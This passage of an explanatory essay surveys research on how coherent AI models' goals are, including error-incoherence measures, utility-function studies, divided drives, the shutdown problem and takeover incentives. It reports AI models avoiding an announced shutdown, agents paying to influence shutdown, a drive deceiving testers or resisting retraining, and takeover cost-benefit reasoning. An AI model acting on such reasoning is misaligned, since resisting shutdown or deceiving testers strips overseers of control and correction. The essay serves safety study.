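Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task 30 times, scoring 1 each time it passes a test and 0 each time it fails. If it passes 6 times, its average score is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of perfect. The bias term is 0.8² = 0.64, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the two add up to an error of 0.8.

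| Attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 of 30 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. A value of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

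The researchers ran the experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 programming problems from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). Other questions asked the models about themselves, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a logarithmic version of the formula, and two other versions gave similar results.

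### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that, on every type of task, error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning about a question. On the programming problems, it rose with the number of actions. The trend was steepest for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level, and more gradual for o4-mini, which started higher.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Raising the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may think, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning on a particular question therefore seems to be a sign that the model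 is unsure of its approach, while a larger budget may give it more chance to correct itself.

Averaging several answers also helped. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contributed 0.1 to the error, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.025 and its share of the error from 50% to 20%. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average those actions.

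The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), made fewer errors on every group of general knowledge questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions.

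A model can improve while its errors become less consistent. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 0.5, and each increase in model size halves bias² but reduces variance by only a quarter. After two increases, the total error has fallen from 1 to about 0.41, while variance's share of it has risen from 50% to 69%.

The same thing happened in a more artificial experiment. The researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned what to aim at before they learned to pursue it reliably. They expect advanced AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue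 a goal nobody intended, but they make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. If a model's error consisted of 0.001 from variance and 0.000001 from bias, at least 99.9% of it would come from variance. The model would still be right almost all the time, and it could still be competently pursuing a harmful goal. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the programming example, the agent that passes 27 times out of 30 has the highest error-incoherence, although it pursues the goal of passing the test far more consistently than the others.

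The critic also argues that the paper emphasised the results that suited its thesis. In most experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The critic doubts that we can learn much about dangerous AI from the small imitating networks, because their errors came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

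Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. Their first reply said the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Their revised summary uses "error incoherence" instead, describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, and presents the effect of longer reasoning as the most robust finding. In a later reply, a member of the team defended the wider argument, saying that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would fail in the same direction each time, so its errors would show up as bias.

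That defence works for a model that pursues the same hidden goal on every attempt, but the measure can miss a conflict between drives. Suppose the office assistant always asks for access when a message mentions security policy, and always uses the stray password when the manager sounds desperate. If researchers send each message 30 times, the response to it never changes, so variance and error-incoherence are both zero, even though the assistant's behaviour depends on which drive the message brings out. An assistant with a single goal that sometimes mistypes a folder's name would have higher error-incoherence.

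### Choices that fit a utility function

Other researchers have studied what models choose instead of what they get wrong. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so that a model couldn't appear to prefer an outcome just because it came first.

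They then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's answers. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, which allows for occasional reversals. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

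The fit improved with the models' capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on the general knowledge questions. Larger models were more decisive, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with a quarter for a model choosing at random. The largest models' preferences over gambles also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

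These results support the view that capability brings coherence, but they don't establish whether the drives merged or one took over. They also don't rule out the gaps in preference that a divided agent might have. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't show a gap. To detect one, researchers would have to offer the same swap in both directions and check whether the model refuses both times, like the diner who keeps whichever pizza he already has.

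One result points towards lasting conflict. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and larger sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than one that falls by a constant proportion each month, and larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better than smaller ones. On Ainslie's account, hyperbolic discounting makes people abandon their own plans.

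A model that discounts in this way could rank outcomes consistently at any one moment and still change its ranking over time. The experiment always compared a delayed sum with an immediate one, so it measured the discount curve but did not observe a model's ranking change.

### When the setting changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences persisted when the questions were translated or reworded. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task in which the question appeared. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, let it reason, and then asked it to choose between two options. In a fifth condition, the models got only the question.

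When the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly changed their choices in 37% of comparisons between two settings. In the one model tested further, rephrasing the question did so in only 10% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the group, made the choices that depended most on the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, made those that depended least.

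The team then repeated a smaller version of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall order was stable across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied, and for the typical pair of outcomes the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own goals or code above preventing one human death in a given region, for six of the seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and bare-question settings.

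One might expect this from a divided agent whose drives respond to context, and it fits poorly with a single fixed exchange rate. But the models may have kept one set of goals and guessed that a teacher, a Reddit reader and a newspaper editor wanted different answers. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish these explanations.

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the setting fixed and changed the strength of the options. If a model prefers a new clinic in a poor town to some other outcome, it should also prefer a new clinic there that offers free treatment. They started from *Utility Engineering*'s outcomes and used an AI model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 seven-step ladders. They had models compare every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference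 for the option held or grew at every step as the option improved.

The 16 model configurations averaged 59.5%. The models clearly understood the ladders, because they chose the better of two steps 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. Coherence did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
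| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, and the smallest version with reasoning beat both larger versions without it. But one version of GLM-4.5, an open model, scored lower with reasoning (70.7%) than without it (79.5%).

The test is so strict that if a model picks an option in 10 of 20 trials and a slightly better version in 9, the whole ladder fails for that comparison. On a looser measure of whether preferences generally rose with the steps, the models scored 0.93 out of 1. The strict test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it gives the same answer at all seven steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its preferences changed little from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues point out that smaller models often learn from larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

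With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the human writing they learned from. A model that had absorbed several conflicting views of freedom might plausibly be internally divided, but a single confused view could also produce this result.

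Stated preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the finding that models' choices are consistent. They then asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised them outcomes they had ranked highly if the work was good. A panel of AI judges rated the work without knowing which incentive each model had been offered. The researchers concluded that consistent choices are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other contexts.

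### Noise, inconsistency and division

These studies measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Hägele and colleagues measured random variation in errors, while Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated choices and treated the remaining irregularities as noise. A model's preferences can therefore become more orderly on average while its mistakes on hard problems become less predictable. Neither result shows how many drives the model has.

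The office assistant can have any one of these problems without the others. Suppose its only drive is to finish tasks and its ranking of methods is stable. If it misreads the folder's name in 3 of 30 attempts, its behaviour is noisy, but its preferences are consistent and it has no internal conflict.

Suppose the assistant never makes a random error but chooses between methods by a crude rule. If one is more than 10 minutes faster, it picks the faster one, and otherwise it picks the more reliable one. Method A takes 30 minutes and works 99% of the time, B takes 22 minutes and works 95% of the time, and C takes 14 minutes and works 90% of the time. The assistant prefers A to B and B to C because in each pair the first is more reliable and only 8 minutes slower. But it prefers C to A because C is 16 minutes faster, so its preferences form a circle even though it has only one drive.

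An agent with a single drive can also behave inconsistently if its information is inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a clock, they should be willing to pay $15 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. An assistant that relied on such estimates could want only to please its manager and still treat her inconsistently.

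Suppose an assistant's permission drive rules out every method that needs a borrowed password, and its drive to finish tasks picks the fastest of the rest. Each drive influences the choice separately, but the assistant always makes the same choice in the same situation, and its choices fit one ranking. This is a simple form of organised division, and an observer who studied only the choices would find no inconsistency.

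Averaging can also make division look like noise. Suppose a model prefers one outcome to another 90% of the time when it writes school essays, but only 20% of the time when it writes Reddit posts. If researchers pool equal numbers of both, the model chooses the first outcome 55% of the time and looks nearly indifferent in the fitted utility function. To see the conflict, they have to analyse the two settings separately, and even then a model that was only guessing what its readers wanted would look the same.

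### Measuring division directly

A direct test would have to measure how much influence each drive has. In the office assistant, researchers would first look for the internal activity associated with the permission drive and the drive to finish tasks. They would then suppress each one separately across many kinds of work and record how the assistant's choices changed. If one drive had taken over, suppressing the other would make almost no difference.

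To distinguish a compromise from a lasting division, researchers would also need to measure how the drives trade off. Suppose the assistant accepts a delay of up to 40 minutes to avoid using a borrowed password when the manager writes calmly, but only 5 minutes when she writes desperately. A single compromise utility function could explain the difference if the desperate message contains news of a real emergency, but if only the tone has changed, the difference would be much harder to explain without separate drives. Offering the same swap in both directions would show whether the assistant has gaps in its preferences. Researchers would have to repeat all of this on increasingly capable models to learn whether division fades.

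The maze experiment came close to the first part of this test, since its researchers strengthened and weakened a mouse's drives towards the cheese and the corner almost independently. But the network controlling the mouse was small and couldn't plan. The experiment that taught models contrasting beliefs about graders measured how one influence grew during the training of a large model, but it didn't look for a rival drive or a compromise between the two. None of the studies of coherence in language models suppressed one drive to see what another would do, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a current model.

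In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about preferences, but the model may not use that information when it chooses. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices changed too. If they could change the activity associated with one group of preferences without affecting another group, that would be some evidence that separate drives lay behind them.

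## What each outcome would mean for safety

Suppose one drive in a capable AI system pushes towards what people want, the other drives push elsewhere, and the friendly drive has a tenth of the influence. How much the friendly drive protects people depends on how the conflict ends and on how many resources its goal takes to satisfy.

### What a tenth of the weight is worth

If the drives merge, the friendly drive's goal has a weight of 0.1 in the compromise utility function. The other drives' goals, treated here as one, have 0.9. Let x be the share of a contested resource, such as energy, that goes to the friendly drive's goal. If both utilities rise in proportion to the share, the agent maximises

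0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x.

If people's share of a resource is x, their utility has weight 0.1, and the other side's has weight 0.9, the weighted total with linear utilities is 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x). This is highest when x is 0, so people get nothing, just as unequal weights gave the whole cake to Alice or Bob. If both utilities are logarithmic, the total is highest when a little more of the resource would add the same amount to it on either side. This gives 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x), so x = 0.1 and people get 10%. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra units lose their value.

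| Utility of a share x, for both sides | Share for the friendly drive's goal |
|---|---|
| x | 0% |
| √x | 1.2% |
| ln x | 10% |
| −1/x | 25% |

If the drives stay divided and use a random ballot for each decision, the friendly drive has a 10% chance of deciding what happens to the whole resource at stake. Over a thousand small decisions, it would control about a tenth of the total. If there is only a single irreversible decision, people have a 90% chance of getting nothing.

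The friendly drive does much better if it needs only a small share of the resource. Suppose its utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its share grows from nothing to 1%, then stays at 1, while the other drives' utility is still proportional to their share. Giving the friendly drive that 1% adds 0.1 to the total and subtracts only 0.009, so it gets everything it wants. The agent would also fully satisfy any other such goal that needed less than a ninth of the resource, but would give nothing to one that needed more.

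In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo hopes that AI systems will treat humans as he treats his childhood goals, though he warns against wishful thinking. The hope is more reasonable if humans want to live comfortably on one planet than if they want to control a share of everything, because the AI would have to give up more for that share as its resources grew.

Safety tests can also mislead when a drive's wishes are easy to satisfy. Suppose the office assistant's drives have merged, with a weight of 0.1 on respecting permissions and 0.9 on finishing tasks. Avoiding a breach is worth 1 to the permission drive, and each minute of delay is worth -0.01 to the task drive. After weighting, avoiding a breach is worth 0.1 and each minute of delay is worth -0.009, so the assistant will wait for access if the delay is under about 11 minutes and breach permissions otherwise. If testers never make it wait longer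 than 10 minutes, they will never see a breach.

Testers who kept increasing the delay would find the limit. They could also learn more from each test than with a divided agent, because a merged agent trades off its goals at one rate. A rate measured on invoices should also apply to payroll.

### When the friendly drive is slightly wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the friendly drive's goals exactly match what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued for value fragility, the idea that a good future has to be steered towards quite specific human values and that getting them slightly wrong could lose nearly everything. Two similar goals may lead to the same actions in ordinary situations but to very different ones in the extreme situations a powerful agent can reach.

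Suppose people care about ten things and the friendly drive has learned nine of them. A powerful agent acting on that drive would devote no resources to the tenth, and might use it up to get more of the others. If the ten values simply add up, people lose about a tenth of what they could have had. If each is essential, as air and water are, they lose everything. So the danger depends partly on whether more of one good thing can make up for the loss of another.

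The harm from slightly wrong values also depends on how hard the agent optimises. An AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty might act almost exactly like one with the right ideas as long as its options were limited. A drive could also avoid some of the harm by caring about how things go by people's own standards rather than by its picture of them. If such a drive had a tenth of the resources, it could hand them over and let people decide how to use them, including for values it never learned.

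### The shutdown button

A bad compromise would be less dangerous if people could always switch the AI off. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that lets them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Thornley's version, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to cause or prevent the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

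*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why no utility function produces this behaviour. Suppose the office assistant might file 100 invoices in a day, file 120, or be off because someone pressed the button. It should try to file 120 rather than 100, but it should not try to move between being off and filing either number. These preferences are strongly incomplete, like those of the two friends sharing a pizza.

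In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have the necessary gaps in their preferences. Under POST, or "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", an agent can prefer one trajectory (roughly, its life until shutdown) to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at any given time.

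As with the pizza, a contract can fill these gaps. Suppose the staff would press the button on 40 days out of 100, leaving the assistant with 30 slow days (100 invoices) and 30 good ones (120 invoices). The assistant could get the button pressed on 20 of the slow days and prevent it from being pressed on 20 days that would then turn out to be good. It would still be off on 40 days, but would now have 50 good days and only 10 slow ones. An agent that has no preference about shutdown as such would not object to this trade. But the assistant would have overruled the staff on 40 days, and the button was meant to let them decide.

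Wentworth and Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences can't make an AI safe to shut down unless someone finds a way around the contract argument. Thornley replies that contracts only fill gaps in an agent's preferences and never reverse a preference it already has. Training should therefore also give the agent a definite preference against giving something up to influence the shutdown button.

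*The Shutdown Problem*, his earlier essay, illustrates this with an agent that can leave the button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it gets a utility of 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, and the chance of early shutdown is 90%. Blocking the button cuts that chance to 10%, but the effort lowers the utilities to 0 and 2. An agent that maximised overall expected utility would block the button, since that gives 1.8 (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2) and leaving it alone gives 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). Yet whether shutdown comes early or late, the agent gets 1 more if it has left the button alone.

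Thornley's rule, Timestep Dominance, requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. This rules out resisting shutdown as long as resistance always uses up resources the agent could have put toward its goals.

That condition may not always hold. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined an AI that makes money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend gives the owner a reason to keep the AI on, but it is also income for the owner, so the AI gives up nothing extra to avoid shutdown.

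The reply also assumes that the preference is more than a habit added by training. If training only added a habit of leaving the button alone, and every underlying drive would gain from the agent staying on, the drives could all agree to remove the habit.

### Training the gaps and paying for them

To create the gaps, Thornley suggests running the agent about ten times in the same situation, erasing its memory each time, and giving it less reward when it repeats a trajectory length. Suppose there are two lengths, each with a starting reward of 1, and each repetition cuts that length's reward by another 10%. An agent that always chose the same length would earn about 6.5 over ten runs, while one that chose at random would average about 8.0. Thornley takes random choice as a sign that the agent has no preference. He expects such an agent not to use resources to change the odds, just as a robot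 sent to fetch either of two identical coffees shouldn't bribe the barista to hand it the left one.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this kind of training on small reinforcement learning agents and two language models. The training roughly halved the average probability that the language models would pay to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's figure fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* counts this as generalisation because the test differed from the training. But a model that interferes in almost a quarter of cases is far from reliably safe to switch off, and the result can't show whether the training's effect would last if an agent's drives bargained with each other.

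The method can also make an agent perform worse. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. If a short game brings 1 coin and a long one brings 100, an agent that is neutral about length chooses at random and averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax. The neutral agent can still get a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run with the best possible run of the same length.

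Thornley also concedes that his agents will be reckless. Suppose an agent cares only about money and can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, after which people will probably shut it down. Stealing pays more for every possible shutdown time, so the agent steals. The agent faces the same trade-off between money and shutdown risk when it chooses between doing its job and disabling the button, so an agent that avoided stealing for fear of shutdown would also disable the button. Thornley proposes that people shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

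Thorstad doubts that the evidence of a problem is good enough to justify the tax. In the study he examines most closely, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided an announced shutdown in 88–95% of runs to continue a list of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The behaviour looks more like a drive to finish the task, which clear instructions can usually outweigh, than a settled goal of survival. But the models had little at stake, and more strategic drives might respond differently to instructions.

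### When one drive takes over

If one drive takes over an agent, safety depends almost entirely on which drive it is. A friendly drive that won would no longer have to compromise with the others. But if it had learned people's values slightly wrong, no other drive would be left to limit the damage.

If an unfriendly drive won, the agent might have little reason to cooperate with people. Value fragility applies in both directions, so an AI with different values may value a future run by people as little as people would value one run by the AI. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values a future under human control at 90, it has a reason to try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it values that future at 5, a chance just above 5% is enough. People could make an attempt less attractive by committing to give AI systems some of what they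 want, as long as the AI believed the commitment.

Tests done before the takeover may reveal little about the goal that eventually wins. In the earlier example of two drives with different patience, the impatient drive to please had half of the spare hour on day 0 and less than a minute by day 100. Testers who approved the assistant on day 0 would have seen a mixture of drives that no longer existed three months later. A drive that plans ahead may also behave well during tests in order to gain influence. For these reasons, one condition in Kwa's plan for corrigible AI was that researchers could look inside a system and tell a real corrigibility shard from a deceptive model pretending to be corrigible.

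A settled goal might be easier to identify, because it has to explain the agent's choices in every context. If testers had 1,000 candidate goals and each test ruled out half of those remaining, ten tests would be enough. With a divided agent, they might have to start again in each new context. Hägele and colleagues' measure would also help with a settled goal, because errors made in pursuit of one hidden goal would show up as bias.

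Testers can infer an agent's goal from its answers only if the agent doesn't know that it is being tested, or doesn't care. If one drive had taken over an agent that planned well, the agent could choose answers that pointed to the wrong goal, so testers would also need evidence from its internal activity. The agent would then have reason to resist retraining, so it is important that developers build in a shutdown mechanism before the conflict between drives ends.

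### When the drives stay divided

Turner thinks that networks with many influences on their decisions would be much easier to align and much safer for people. He argues that it is easier to get some of an AI's motivations right than all of them, and that the more interests take part in a bargain, the more likely it is that some are friendly.

If each drive has an independent 10% chance of being friendly, an agent with one drive has a 10% chance of being friendly, while an agent with ten equal drives has about a 65% chance of having at least one friendly drive (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Friendly drives hold a tenth of the influence on average in both cases, so division makes them more likely to have some influence, but usually only a small share. This is a large improvement if people's wishes take few resources to satisfy, and a much smaller one if people want a share of everything. In the remaining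 35% of cases, all ten drives ignore people, which is not obviously better for them than a single drive that does.

Turner also argues that the friendly drive doesn't have to track kindness perfectly. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest score on an imperfect measure of kindness tends to pick one whose score is too high. If it scored 10,000 equally good plans with random errors of typical size 1, the winner's score would be about 3.9 too high. Turner hopes that an agent whose drives shape its planning directly would not search for such mistakes.

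rpglover64, a commenter on this argument, found it convincing as a way to avoid the need for a perfect judge, but doubted that the result would be robust. A slightly stronger drive for candy might suddenly make it attractive to kill everyone and take their candy. Suppose buying candy brings 10 pieces, and killing everyone brings 1,000 but costs 500 points with the drive to protect people. If each piece is worth 0.50 points to the candy drive, buying scores 5 and killing scores 0. If training raises this to 0.51, buying scores 5.1 and killing scores 10. A 2% change in one drive has reversed the decision, although nothing in the agent's earlier behaviour would have warned of it.

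rpglover64 also doubted that training could produce a drive to value humans that was precise enough for difficult cases. It might keep people alive but unconscious, or respect their autonomy so much that it did nothing, in which case its developers would probably replace it with something more dangerous. This is value fragility again, in a drive that has only part of the control.

A divided agent is hard to test because a drive that is active in one context may never activate in another. If an assistant completes 300 independent invoice tests without a breach, testers can be about 95% confident that its breach rate on similar invoice work is below 1%. They have learned much less about how it would handle a medical emergency or a desperate message from the manager.

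### What a veto can and can't do

Cautious drives could protect people if they had a veto over the agent's plans, but Kwa objected in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* that fewer plans pass as optimisation grows. Suppose each side effect of a plan independently has a 5% chance of being unacceptable. A plan with 5 side effects then has a 77% chance of being acceptable, but one with 200 has about a 1 in 28,500 chance.

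The AI could keep searching until a plan passed, but this would weaken the veto. Suppose the cautious drives mistakenly approve 1 in 10,000 unacceptable plans. For every 28,500 plans with 200 side effects, they would approve about one acceptable plan and three unacceptable ones, so about three-quarters of the approved plans would be unacceptable. A veto is therefore more useful for an agent that considers a few simple plans than for one that searches a huge number of complicated ones.

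### How oversight changes the bargain

People outside the agent can also affect the balance between its drives. Nash's bargaining rule shows how a friendly drive could gain influence just by being able to warn them, as Ngo suggested. Suppose a friendly drive and a hostile one are dividing 100 points of influence, and each point is worth the same to either drive, however many it already has. If they fail to agree, the hostile drive gets 80, the friendly drive gets nothing, and conflict wastes the other 20. If they agree, Nash's rule splits those 20 points equally, so the friendly drive gets 10.

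Suppose that without a deal, the friendly drive would warn the developers, who would retrain the system, leaving the hostile drive with 20 points and the friendly drive with 40. An agreement would still save 40 points, which the drives would split equally, so the friendly drive would get 60. If the developers acted on only half of the warnings, the friendly drive would get 35 from the agreement. Oversight can therefore help even if no warning is sent, but only if the hostile drive expects the developers to listen and can't block the message.

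The same bargain gives the friendly drive a reason to keep quiet, because its extra influence depends on the deal. Developers who receive no warnings therefore can't conclude that all the drives are friendly. They might learn more by suppressing the suspected hostile drive in a copy of the system and questioning that copy, since the friendly drive would have no deal to protect there.
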